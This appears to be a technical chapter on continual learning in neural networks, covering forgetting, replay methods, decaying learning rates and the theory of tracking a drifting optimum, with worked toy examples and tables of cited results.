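Suppose that input A drops out of the stream on 1 March, and that its correct output may either still be 1 or have changed to −1. The data arriving after 1 March are the same in both cases, so any update rule will produce the same weights and the same output r for A. The errors |r − 1| and |r + 1| add up to at least 2, so the network is wrong by at least 1 in at least one of the two cases. More computing power or a better learning rate cannot help, because the data contain no information about whether the correct output changed.

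Research benchmarks usually assume that the answers to old tasks are still right, so the standard measure of forgetting counts every rise in error on those tasks as a loss. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting defects in factory products, acknowledges that its tasks do not capture evolving quality standards or long-term changes in the correct labels. For example, a scratch that passed inspection in spring might count as a defect by autumn.

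In *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain* (2026), by contrast, a model that predicts late deliveries starts with 59,490 orders from one dataset and adapts in turn to three others, the last with 568,545 records. The paper reports that adaptation recovers much of the model's predictive performance across these environments. Losing the old patterns would not hurt a company that has changed its carriers for good, but a company that is trying out a new carrier for three months will need them again.

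Something outside the input stream has to specify what the network must still know. At Bosch, the engineering company, the factory's records show that older product configurations remain in operation after new ones enter production, so the maintenance model must keep handling both. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied 25 configurations over five years. Keeping all the sensor data and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible at that volume. Continual-learning methods predicted better than ordinary fine-tuning, online learning, domain adaptation and separate models for each configuration, and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent relative to these baselines.

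That is unusually direct evidence that the problem costs money, but the 40 per cent does not measure forgetting alone, because the system also used robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up when predictions are off. Separate models for each configuration share no weights, so training one cannot make another forget. Where continual learning beat them, the advantage presumably came from what the configurations have in common.

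A specification can replace such records when somebody can write down what must stay true. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) applies this to a language model that proposes settings for a computing system. The operator trains a small set of added weights on each arriving batch, and a validator checks every proposed setting against a list of constraints. If a setting breaks one, the validator rejects it and the last accepted setting stays in force. The paper acknowledges that the validator can't catch violations of a constraint missing from the list, or settings that are allowed but poor. The specification therefore protects a case that no longer appears in the input only if whoever wrote it thought of that case.

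Without records or a specification to go by, a person must choose what the network still has to know. ByteDance's engineers made one such choice in advance when they set how long a row can be inactive before it expires. They cannot tell from the stream whether that period is too short.

### Replay

The most direct repair is replay, which mixes earlier examples into current training. The operator keeps a store of old examples, or a way of generating them. At each step the training program draws some of these along with the new ones and follows the gradient of

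L_total = L_new + λL_replay

where λ sets how much the old examples count. The gradient now includes the slope of the old loss, so any step that damages an old response meets resistance from the next step onwards.

Suppose every step in the three-weight model uses both A and B, with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. A's output still falls at first, from 1 to about 0.68 after five steps, but then recovers as the weights approach the joint solution. Without replay, it fell to 0.25 and stayed there.

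*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained a classifier of radar signals on ten tasks in sequence and found that replay greatly reduced forgetting but did not stop it. After one pass through each task, plain fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 21.2 per cent, and its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by 47.3 points. The best of the simple replay methods reached 59.1 per cent, with a fall of 7.8 points. Five passes per task raised that method's average accuracy to 67.3 per cent, but its accuracy on earlier tasks then fell by 13.2 points.

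*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a robot that learned to make a steak sandwich and then trained on other tasks. It completed all four steps just after learning them. Without replay, it skipped the steak after one more task, dropped the bread off the plate after three, and completed none of the steps after four. With either stored or generated replay, it still made the sandwich after four more tasks, though both versions became clumsier on old tasks and the robot sometimes dropped a fried egg.

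The share of old data can be small. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a 10 per cent share let a model retain a substantial amount of what it learned in its original training. *Frozen in Time* (2026) trained a model of physical systems on simulated flow past a cylinder and then on laboratory measurements. It tested replay shares down to 1 per cent, and even a small share of simulated data largely restored performance on the simulations. However, replay protects performance only on the cases it includes. The replayed data covered only the cylinder, and the first round of training had already badly damaged the model's performance on other physical systems.

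*Forget Forgetting* (2025) found less benefit from keeping earlier data when a language model was trained on eight tasks. The average score was 0.35 with plain fine-tuning, 0.33 with 20 per cent of the earlier data kept, 0.40 with 40 per cent, and 0.38 with 60 or 80 per cent. Keeping earlier data also raised training time from about 137 minutes to between 315 and 449. Evidently, no percentage is safe for an operator to adopt without testing.

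Marek and colleagues got better results with a different form of replay. They trained a language model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. During fine-tuning, they penalised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new ones on replayed text, with λ = 10, which almost eliminated forgetting. Text that the model itself had generated worked about as well as the real data, so the operator needed to store only a copy of the old model.

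The same method worked on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, which the researchers trained on some 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's original training data are not public, so they prompted the model with only the marker that opens a text, and it generated articles and code resembling that data. They also tried replaying another model's training data. This worked equally well with the KL penalty, but with the ordinary next-word loss it caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

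In smaller models that learned Spanish after English, replay let the team finish sooner by using a high learning rate, without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes. Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Self-generated replay also carries some risk of model collapse if an operator repeats it for years, because each round of examples comes from a model trained partly on the previous round. The toy experiments covered at most four tasks in sequence.

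*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules replay by the size of the weight updates instead of the usual fixed number of steps, because the same number of steps can move the weights by very different amounts. It spaces the replays along a forgetting curve like the one psychologists use for human memory. The method consistently reduced forgetting in models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. Under a decaying learning rate, this kind of schedule would replay less and less often.

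Text takes little space to store, but high-volume machines produce more sensor data than a factory can retain, and *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) notes that storing samples may require users' permission. García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay*, avoid storing raw data by keeping representative prototypes and generating examples from them. Stored examples can also go out of date, and replaying them then reinforces wrong answers until someone removes the examples.

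Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, dispense with the store by rebuilding old examples from the weights. For certain networks, long training pushes the weights θ towards a weighted sum of the network's gradients on its training examples. The method starts with random inputs xᵢ and adjusts them, along with coefficients λᵢ, to minimise

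‖θ − Σ λᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

where Φ is the network's output. The resulting inputs resemble the old training data, and the program mixes them with the new. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on data from precision machining at Bosch and reported large gains. The theory excludes many common designs, including networks with bias terms, so it does not carry over directly to large language models.

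Security researchers developed the same technique to attack trained networks and recover their private training data. An operator who deletes stored examples to protect privacy may therefore still have some of them in the network's weights.

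## What a decaying learning rate preserves and what it costs

Annealing lowers the learning rate on a schedule. Unlike replay, it doesn't require storing or generating old examples. As the network's updates shrink, new training disrupts less of what it has already learned, but it also becomes harder for the network to learn anything new.

### How long a learning rate remembers

Take the network with one weight w and the update w ← (1 − η)w + ηy, and suppose it has to estimate the mean of a stream of numbers y₁, y₂ and so on. If the learning rate at step t is 1/t, the update becomes

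wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (1/t)(yₜ − wₜ₋₁) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ)/t

so w is always the plain average of the whole stream so far, and the first example counts as much as the latest. With a constant η, the example that arrived k steps ago has a share of η(1 − η)ᵏ in the result. At η = 0.01 that share halves every 69 steps, and the latest 100 examples make up 63 per cent of the total. This is the sense in which a constant learning rate remembers about 1/η examples.

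With a learning rate of 1/t, the network's memory covers everything it has seen. This suits a stream in which two cases with targets 1 and −1 alternate in runs of a thousand. The weight peaks at 1 after the first run, 1/3 after the third and 1/21 after the twenty-first, as it approaches the best compromise, 0. With a constant rate of 0.0001, the weight keeps swinging between about −0.05 and 0.05 indefinitely, and an operator has to know the length of the runs to choose even that rate.

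The same long memory slows adaptation when the correct answer changes. Suppose the target is 1 for a million examples and then becomes −1 permanently. With a learning rate of 1/t, the weight needs another million examples to get halfway to the new target. With a constant rate of 0.01, it needs 69.

### The Robbins–Monro conditions

The theory of decaying rates is older than most neural networks. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level of a treatment at which the average response equals a chosen value α, when each trial gives only a noisy response y. In one of their examples, the experimenter learns only whether a subject responded at the level tried. Their rule raises the level x after a low response and lowers it after a high one:

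xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ)

If the "response" is the gradient of a loss on a random example and α is zero, this is ordinary gradient descent on a stream, as *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) points out. In today's notation the conditions on the learning rates are

Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞

A rate of 1/t meets both. An inequality in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) makes it clear what each condition does. It applies to a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single minimum and curvature that never falls below some positive number μ. Write "gap" for the expected difference between the current loss and its minimum. In slightly simplified form,

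gapₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − μηₜ) gapₜ + ½βMηₜ²

where β is an upper limit on the curvature and M measures the noise in the gradients. The first term shrinks the gap by a fraction proportional to the learning rate. If the rates add up to a finite number, the shrinking factors multiply to something above zero, and the guarantee leaves part of the starting gap in place for good. The second term adds noise in proportion to the square of the rate, so a finite sum of squares keeps the total noise finite. A constant rate meets the first condition and fails the second. The inequality then lets the gap shrink quickly at first, but only to about ½βMη/μ.

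The condition on the squares is stricter than necessary. *New Convergence Aspects of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2018) proves that gradient descent converges on strongly convex losses whenever the rates shrink to zero and their sum is infinite. This allows a rate of 1/√t, even though its squares add up to infinity. Gradient descent still converges because the pull towards the minimum also shrinks the noise left over from earlier steps.

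The requirement that the learning rates sum to infinity cannot be relaxed in the same way, and it can cause a deployed network to forget. Robbins and Monro prove convergence from any initial value. In their setting the starting point was a guess, so it was useful for its influence to disappear. In a deployed network, the starting weights contain everything it learned before release. If the loss on the live stream has a single minimum, the theorem guarantees that training will eventually replace all of that with what the stream teaches. This does no harm if the stream is representative, but on any other stream the proof of convergence is also a proof that the network will forget.

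### Summed learning rate in the three-weight model

Suppose that the model with inputs A and B answers A correctly and then trains only on B. Each step multiplies B's error by 1 − 2ηₜ, because B feeds two weights. Adding up the movement of the shared middle weight gives for small learning rates

output for A ≈ 1 − 0.75(1 − e^(−2S))

output for B ≈ −1 + 1.5e^(−2S)

where S is the sum of all the learning rates so far. The shape of the schedule makes almost no difference except through S.

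| Learning rate at step t | S after 1,000 steps | A after 1,000 steps (target 1) | B after 1,000 steps (target −1) | A in the limit | B in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.01/t | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.01/t² | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

With a constant learning rate, the network learns B completely but forgets as much of A as training on B can make it forget. With a rate of 0.01/t², A's output stays above 0.97 permanently, but B's output barely moves from its starting value of 0.5, so the network never learns B. A network can fully adapt or fully forget only if the sum of its learning rates over time is infinite.

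The schedule in the middle row meets both Robbins–Monro conditions, so it must eventually reach the same result as the constant rate. But halving B's error takes about 600 trillion steps. With a rate of c/t, B's error falls roughly as t^(−2c), so the speed of learning depends heavily on the starting rate c. At c = 0.25, the error is down to 2 per cent of its initial value after a thousand steps, and A's output has fallen to 0.26. Two schedules can therefore satisfy the same theorem but have nearly opposite effects over any period an operator cares about.

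It also matters when the step counter starts. Between steps t₀ and t₁, a rate of c/t adds about c ln(t₁/t₀) to the sum of the rates. If c = 1 and the model starts training on B after a thousand steps, it takes 414 more steps to halve the error on B. After a million steps, it takes 414,000. A network that has trained for longer therefore forgets and learns more slowly, in the same proportion, unless its operator raises the rate again, which is called re-warming.

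Part of this argument carries over to networks of any size. If no gradient is ever longer than G, training moves the weights by at most GS in total, and the loss on any old input rises by at most G²S. The bound doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss, and it holds for every possible stream, including a hostile one. It also limits learning, because the loss on any new input can't fall by more than G²S. If an operator sets S low enough to guarantee that no old loss will rise by more than 0.1, no new loss can fall by more than 0.1 either. In a large network, G may also be hard to bound tightly, and a looser bound requires a smaller S for the same guarantee.

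### When settling down is a mistake

Engineers who design adaptive filters and similar systems often reject decay for this reason. Ying and Sayed (2015), in *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I*, note that a rate proportional to 1/t removes gradient noise in the long run but also turns off adaptation, so the system can no longer follow a drifting optimum. A constant rate keeps the system adapting, but the noise never dies away. They also show that, for strongly convex losses, a constant rate approaches the neighbourhood of the optimum exponentially fast, while the error under a 1/t schedule falls only as 1/t. A constant rate can therefore be attractive even without drift if getting close to the optimum is enough. Under drift, the best constant rate depends on how fast the optimum moves.

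In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver describe a simple problem whose rules never change, but on which an algorithm that keeps tracking beats every algorithm that converges. They report the same effect in a program that learns to play Go.

The alternating runs of a thousand show how this can happen. A weight that has converged to 0 has an error of 1 and a loss of 0.5 on every example. A weight trained at a constant rate of 0.01 is badly wrong after each switch but soon recovers, and its average loss on the next example is about 0.1. By the end of a run, though, it has completely forgotten the other case, and its average loss on a test with equal numbers of both cases would be 1, twice that of the converged weight. ByteDance tested on upcoming traffic, which favours a short memory. Whether decay helps or hurts therefore depends partly on whether the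 operator needs the model to do well on upcoming examples or on both cases.

### Lower rates for later tasks

The earlier empirical case for decay comes from Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*. They start from the observation that the gradient on an old task is close to zero once the network has learned it. The Taylor expansion then leaves only the curvature term, so

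forgetting ≈ ½ΔwᵀHΔw ≤ ½λ‖Δw‖²

where Δw is the movement of the weights during later training, H is the table of curvatures of the old loss, and λ is the largest curvature in any direction. Forgetting should be low if the old task sits in a wide, flat valley and the weights then stay near it. A high learning rate tends to find wide valleys, and a low one limits movement afterwards. Their recipe therefore starts high and multiplies the rate by a fixed factor after each task. It adds small batches and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

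They tested the two halves of this idea on a pair of tasks made from handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled. The forgetting score was 1.6 when they used the recipe on both tasks, 4.8 on the first only, 12.5 on the second only, and 19.4 on neither. Using it on the second task cut the distance the weights moved from about 175 to 75, but the width of the valley found on the first task mattered more. Their bound, ½λ‖Δw‖², misses this. With the measured curvatures and distances, it gives values in the thousands and ranks the two cases where only one task used the recipe in the wrong order. The distance the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly here, as it did in the experiments behind *RL's Razor*.

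The recipe did very well on longer sequences. The table gives average accuracy after 20 tasks, with the average fall from each earlier task's best accuracy in brackets, both in percentage points. The replay method stored one example per class for each task, and joint training used all the tasks at once.

| Training method | Shuffled digits | Rotated digits | Photographs (Split CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
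| Plain gradient descent | 44.4 (53) | 46.3 (52) | 40.4 (31) |
| Replay | 72.4 (16) | 69.2 (21) | 46.9 (21) |
| Decay, dropout and small batches | 80.1 (9) | 70.8 (10) | 59.9 (8) |
| Joint training | 86.5 (0) | 87.3 (0) | 64.8 (0) |

On the rotated digits, adding the recipe to replay raised accuracy by another 9 points, so the recipe adds some protection beyond what replay provides.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to the decay, because dropout changed along with it. *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning* (2020) also combined decay with dropout, and found that the networks that forgot most slowly were slowest to learn new tasks. The test may also have been too short to show whether the network could keep learning. The rate began at 0.1 and fell by a fifth after each task, reaching about 0.0014 for the twentieth. Rates that fall by a constant factor have a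 finite sum, and the first twenty tasks account for almost 99 per cent of it, so another twenty tasks would have to be learned within the remaining 1 per cent.

A bachelor's thesis by Sobocińska (2025), *Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the learning rate. She trained a small network on digits at three rotations, with full replay of all earlier data, and tried 15 constant rates with 20 runs of each. Accuracy on the first rotation usually dropped just after a switch and then recovered, much as A's output dipped in the three-weight model. At a rate of 0.001 the drop disappeared, but accuracy stayed low even after five times the usual training. A rate of 0.005 left a minimal drop and gave much better accuracy. Higher rates improved final accuracy further but deepened the drop. She also searched 4,400 settings of two schedules that start each task at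 a low rate and then raise it, and concluded that a well-tuned constant rate was the most robust choice. The experiment is small, but it shows that the learning rate still matters with full replay.

### Restarted and continuous decay

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed theory so far of how a learning rate schedule affects forgetting. It considers T tasks learned in sequence, with n training examples and N steps of gradient descent for each, and no access to old data. It analyzes three schedules: a constant rate c, a rate that decays as c/t and restarts at c with each new task, and a rate that decays as c/t across all tasks without restarting.

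They split the forgetting of task i into three parts. Let R_D(w) be the expected loss on fresh examples of the task and R_S(w) the average loss on its training examples. With wᵢ for the weights just after task i and w_T for those at the end, forgetting is the expected value of

[R_D(w_T) − R_S(w_T)] + [R_S(w_T) − R_S(wᵢ)] + [R_S(wᵢ) − R_D(wᵢ)]

The middle bracket is empirical forgetting, the rise in loss on the examples the network trained on. The outer brackets are generalisation gaps, the differences between the loss on fresh examples and the loss on training examples, one at the end of the sequence and one just after task i.

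To bound empirical forgetting, Zheng and colleagues add up the interference inequality over every later step. The result is

empirical forgetting ≤ −G + ½βL² × (sum of squared later rates)

Here L limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and β limits the loss's curvature. The cumulative gradient alignment G is the sum, over all later steps, of the learning rate times the gradient product from the interference inequality. It is negative if the tasks mostly conflict.

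As N grows, the second-order term increases in proportion to N under a constant rate, levels off under restarted decay, and shrinks as 1/N under continuous decay. The next table gives this term and the plain sum of the rates for the fifth of ten tasks with 3,550 steps each, the number of steps in one of their experiments.

| Schedule | Sum of later rates | Sum of squared later rates |
|---|---|---|
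| Constant | 17,750c | 17,750c² |
| Restarted decay | 44c | at most 10c² |
| Continuous decay | 0.69c | at most 0.00003c² |

G remains when the learning rate decays. Its size is at most L² times the sum of the rates, which is about c ln(T/i) under continuous decay. That sum doesn't change when each task is trained for longer, but it grows without limit as tasks are added. In the three-weight model, an extreme case, conflict between the gradients causes about 99 per cent of the final loss on A at a constant rate of 0.01, and second-order terms cause the rest.

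Zheng and colleagues bound the generalisation gaps using how much the final loss could change if one training example were replaced. With convex losses and moderate rates, later training cannot push the networks trained with and without the replacement further apart, so the bound for an old task never grows. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so each step can magnify the difference. With cβ = 0.1 and the numbers in the table, the difference grows from task 5 to task 10 by a factor of at most about 98 under restarted decay and 1.07 under continuous decay. There is no non-convex result of this kind for a constant rate.

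These are all upper limits, so a smaller one does not prove that a network forgets less. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, independent examples within each task, and limits L and β that hold for all settings of the weights. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption may be restrictive. Many standard networks violate it because they use units whose slope jumps at zero. Examples in a live stream are also not independent, and the stream has no marked task boundaries at which to restart the decay.

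Their experiments nevertheless follow the theory fairly well. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of photographs into ten tasks. On it, they trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, with starting learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and between 10 and 100 passes through each task's data. Both forms of decay generally reduced forgetting compared with a constant rate. Continuous decay kept forgetting close to zero throughout but gave the lowest average accuracy of the three schedules. The trends were similar on Split MiniImageNet, with 20 tasks and a different network, ResNet-18.

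The sums of the learning rates explain the low accuracy. With c = 0.1 and 3,550 steps per task, the rates add up to 0.88 in the first task, 0.07 in the second and 0.01 in the tenth. The network forgot little because it barely trained after the first task. Mirzadeh's team, by contrast, gave their second task 80 per cent of the first task's total learning rate. This difference probably explains much of why decay raised average accuracy in their experiments but lowered it in these.

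More surprisingly, the measured alignment G was large and positive under a constant rate, especially for the earliest tasks. That alone should have reduced the old losses. Yet these networks generally forgot the most, so second-order harm must have outweighed the benefit. This is the reverse of what happens in the three-weight model, and it helps explain why lowering the rate can greatly reduce forgetting in a real network even though it cannot resolve a conflict between gradients.

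Zheng and colleagues also tried GEM, a method that stores some old examples and corrects each update so that it does not oppose their gradients. GEM gave the best accuracy and the least forgetting under constant and restarted rates, and its advantage was larger under the constant rate. It made little difference under continuous decay, where accuracy was low with or without it.

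## How fast to learn when the target moves

A network that has to follow drift needs a learning rate that stays above some floor. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, work out how high that floor should be. Let w*ₜ be the best weights at step t and wₜ the actual ones, so the tracking error is the distance between them. The loss is strongly convex at every step, with curvature of at least μ in the flattest direction and at most L in the steepest. The gradient noise has variance at most σ², and the best weights move by about Δ per step. With a constant learning rate η of at most 1/(2L),

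E‖wₜ − w*ₜ‖² ≲ (1 − μη)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*₀‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

where E means the expected value and ≲ hides a constant factor that is the same for every problem.

The first term is the start-up error, which decays exponentially. The second is the accumulated noise. Each step adds about η²σ² to the squared error, and that contribution decays over about 1/(μη) steps, so the total is about ησ²/μ. The third is the lag. At each step the network closes a fraction μη of the gap to the target while the target moves away by Δ, so the gap settles where the two balance, at Δ/(μη).

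Raising η increases the noise and reduces the lag. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives σ²/μ = 2Δ²/(μ²η³), so the best constant rate is

η* = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

or 1/(2L) if that is smaller. The cap is there because a gradient step overshoots in the steepest direction if the rate is too high, and above 2/L each overshoot is larger than the last. The next table gives the noise and lag terms for μ = σ = L = 1 and Δ = 0.001.

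| Learning rate | Noise | Squared lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.0126 (best) | 0.0126 | 0.0063 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

When the target moves steadily in one direction, a learning rate of 1/t does far worse in the long run than a constant rate. A 1/t rate makes the estimate a plain average of everything so far, which lags by Δt/2 if the target moves Δ per step. With Δ = 0.001, the lag is 50 units after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.08 for a constant rate of 0.0126. The average is most accurate after about 126 steps, when its squared error is roughly 0.012. After that, the error from lag grows faster than the error from noise shrinks.

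In a deployed recommender, engineers can directly measure σ², the scatter between gradients computed on different batches with the same weights. They can estimate L from how sharply the gradient changes after a small change in the weights. Δ and μ are harder to estimate. Δ is the distance the ideal weights move between training steps as listeners' tastes change, and nobody knows the ideal weights. μ is the curvature in the flattest direction, and a large network may have directions with no curvature.

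The cube root makes the rate less sensitive to mistakes about Δ. In the example, overestimating Δ eightfold makes the rate four times too high and the error 2.7 times the minimum, while underestimating it eightfold makes the rate four times too low and the error 5.5 times the minimum. An operator who cares only about tracking should therefore choose a higher rate when unsure of Δ, although a higher rate also makes the network forget cases absent from the current data faster.

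Under steady drift, doubling the batch size doubles the best learning rate but leaves the smallest achievable error, which is proportional to (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3), unchanged. The larger batch halves σ², but each step then covers twice as much of the stream, so Δ doubles and the product Δσ² stays the same.

The bound is an average over many runs, but a deployed network runs only once, so Cutler and colleagues also prove a version that assumes very large noise and very large moves of the target are rare. At any chosen time, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise and lag together exceed their average bound by at most a constant times log(e/δ). For a 1 per cent risk (δ = 0.01), the logarithm is 5.6.

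### Annealing to a floor

A rate of 0.0126 keeps a network close to its target but gets it there slowly, halving the starting distance only every 55 steps. Cutler and colleagues show that under drift it is better to start at the cap, 1/(2L), and lower the rate in stages than to keep it constant, which was the usual advice. Each new rate is midway between the previous one and η*, so the rate falls toward η*, where the operator can leave it.

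Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) give explicit stage lengths in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*. After the first stage, the lengths are inversely proportional to the learning rate. Their constants differ slightly and put the floor on the rate at 0.02 in this example. For a single weight that starts 100 units from its target, their schedule runs through rates of 0.5, 0.26, 0.14, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.035 in 245 steps and brings the expected squared error down to about 0.019. A constant rate of 0.02 would leave an error of roughly 0.5 after the same number of steps and need about 100 more to reach 0.019.

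The saving is larger when the drift is small relative to the noise. Write D for the squared starting distance and F for the smallest achievable squared error. Up to constant factors, the two approaches take

constant rate: (σ²/(μ²F)) · log(D/F) steps

annealed rate: (L/μ) · log(D/F) + σ²/(μ²F) steps

With little drift, F is small and σ²/(μ²F) is large. A constant rate multiplies that large number by the logarithm, whereas annealing only adds the logarithm to it, because the high early rates remove the starting error quickly and the low later rates only have to remove the noise that the high rates left. If Δ/σ is above √(μ/(16L³)), which is 0.25 in the example, the best constant rate is at the cap and annealing has no benefit.

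### Correlated noise and uneven drift

These results assume that the noise averages zero at every step, whatever came before. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, a paper from October, allows noise that persists from one step to the next. The update is w ← (1 − η)w + ηF(w), where F is a linear map plus a constant, and the learner observes F(w) with noise. F brings any two points closer together by at least a fraction κ, so it has exactly one fixed point, the w that satisfies F(w) = w, and this is the moving target. Gradient descent on a suitably scaled quadratic loss has this form. Over T steps, the total expected squared error is at most

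‖w₁ − w*₁‖²/(ηκ) + ητσ²T/(κ(2 − ηκ)) + W/(η²κ²)

where W is the sum of the squared distances the target moves, and τ measures how strongly the noise persists. Independent noise has τ = 1.

For steady drift, W is about TΔ², and the best rate becomes (2Δ²/(κτσ²))^(1/3), which is the earlier formula with τσ² in place of σ². If neighbouring noise terms have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, τ is 19. In the running example, the best rate then falls from 0.0126 to 0.0047, and the bound on the average squared error rises from 0.019 to 0.13. Persistent noise therefore lowers the best rate and drift raises it, but the two can look the same over a short period, so a week of Christmas songs could be either.

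Khodadadian also proves that, for a single weight with Gaussian noise and a certain range of drift, no method can beat this growth rate, even one that sees all future observations in advance. The lower and upper bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants are 1/8192 and 2, so they differ by a factor of about 16,000.

W is much larger for sudden drift than for gradual drift over the same distance. A target that moves 100 units in 100,000 equal steps has W = 0.1, while one that moves 100 units in a single jump has W = 10,000. For the jump, the formula gives a rate of about 0.58 instead of 0.0126. A constant rate handles a jump poorly because a rate this high would leave the weight jittering for the 99,999 steps when the target doesn't move.

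However, W does not depend on the direction of the target's moves. If the target moves 0.001 up or down at random instead of always up, W is the same, but many of the moves cancel. For a single weight with these random moves, an exact calculation gives a best rate of about 0.001 and a squared error of about 0.001. If the target always moves up, the same rate gives a squared error of 1. Choosing a good rate therefore requires knowing more than how far the target moves per step.

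### Momentum

Most large networks train with momentum, which adds a fraction β (commonly 0.9) of the previous step to the current one. Averaging past gradients smooths out noise, but when the target drifts, the older gradients point towards where it used to be.

Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*, proved that for a small constant learning rate η, and a momentum parameter β not too close to 1, adding momentum has almost the same effect as raising the rate to η/(1 − β), which is ten times η when β = 0.9. The weights stay close, at every step, to those of plain gradient descent at the higher rate. Their proof covers strongly convex losses with a fixed target, and they saw the same equivalence in simulations with small neural networks.

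Sahu and colleagues studied momentum with a moving target. Their upper bound on its noise term is 1/(1 − β) times the bound for plain gradient descent at the same nominal rate. They ran both methods on a strongly convex problem with 100 weights, where the target moved 0.01 per step in random directions. The table gives some of their squared tracking errors after 5,000 steps, with the effective rate from the earlier equivalence added.

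| Method | Nominal rate | Effective rate | Error, noise 0.1 | Error, noise 0.5 | Error, noise 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Momentum, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.36 | 3.90 |
| Plain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 2.63 | 4.11 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.17 | 27.4 | 40.7 |

Momentum lowers the error in the second row and raises it sharply in the last. The effective rate explains most of this pattern, although Sahu and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise suppression. Plain gradient descent at 0.01 was too slow for this target, so doubling the effective rate helped. At an effective rate of 0.1, the two methods give similar errors. An operator who turns on momentum should therefore lower the nominal rate.

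They also prove that after an abrupt change, momentum must lag for at least on the order of L/(μ(1 − β)) steps, which they call an inertia window. With β = 0.9 and the steepest curvature 1,000 times the flattest, the window is around 10,000 steps. But the proof covers only nominal learning rates up to about (1 − β)²/L. At that limit the effective rate is (1 − β)/L, and plain gradient descent at that rate would take about as long, so much of the proven lag comes from the limit on the rate. They acknowledge that the stability condition behind their upper bounds can be conservative in practice.

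### Regret against a moving comparison

Tracking bounds describe the error when drift has a known typical size. Regret bounds cover the loss a learner accumulates when the changes come in the worst possible pattern, and they depend heavily on what the learner is compared with. In an example from *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013), the loss is x² for the first half of T steps, which is lowest at x = 0, and x² − 2x for the second half, which is lowest at x = 1. The best fixed choice is x = ½. A learner that stays there has zero static regret, which is measured against the best fixed choice, but a dynamic regret of T/4, which is measured against the best choice at each step.

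Besbes and colleagues limit how much the loss can change by a variation budget V. To compute the variation, take the largest change in the loss at any setting of the weights between one step and the next, and add these up over time. The budget may go on one large change or many small ones. With noisy gradients, the smallest dynamic regret that any method can guarantee grows as

√(VT) for strongly convex losses

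V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for losses that are only convex

apart from constant factors. Over a million steps with V = 1, these come to 1,000 and 10,000. Without any change, the corresponding figures would be about 14 (the logarithm of a million) and 1,000.

The proof of the lower bound for convex losses uses an adversary who divides time into blocks and, at the start of each, picks one of two nearly flat loss functions at random. The functions are so similar that a learner using noisy gradients cannot reliably identify the current one before the block ends, but they differ enough that a wrong guess noticeably increases its loss. Changing the learning rate cannot solve this problem, because the learner receives information too slowly.

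If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average loss never approaches the best possible. This agrees with the tracking bound, in which a target that moves at a constant pace leaves a permanent error.

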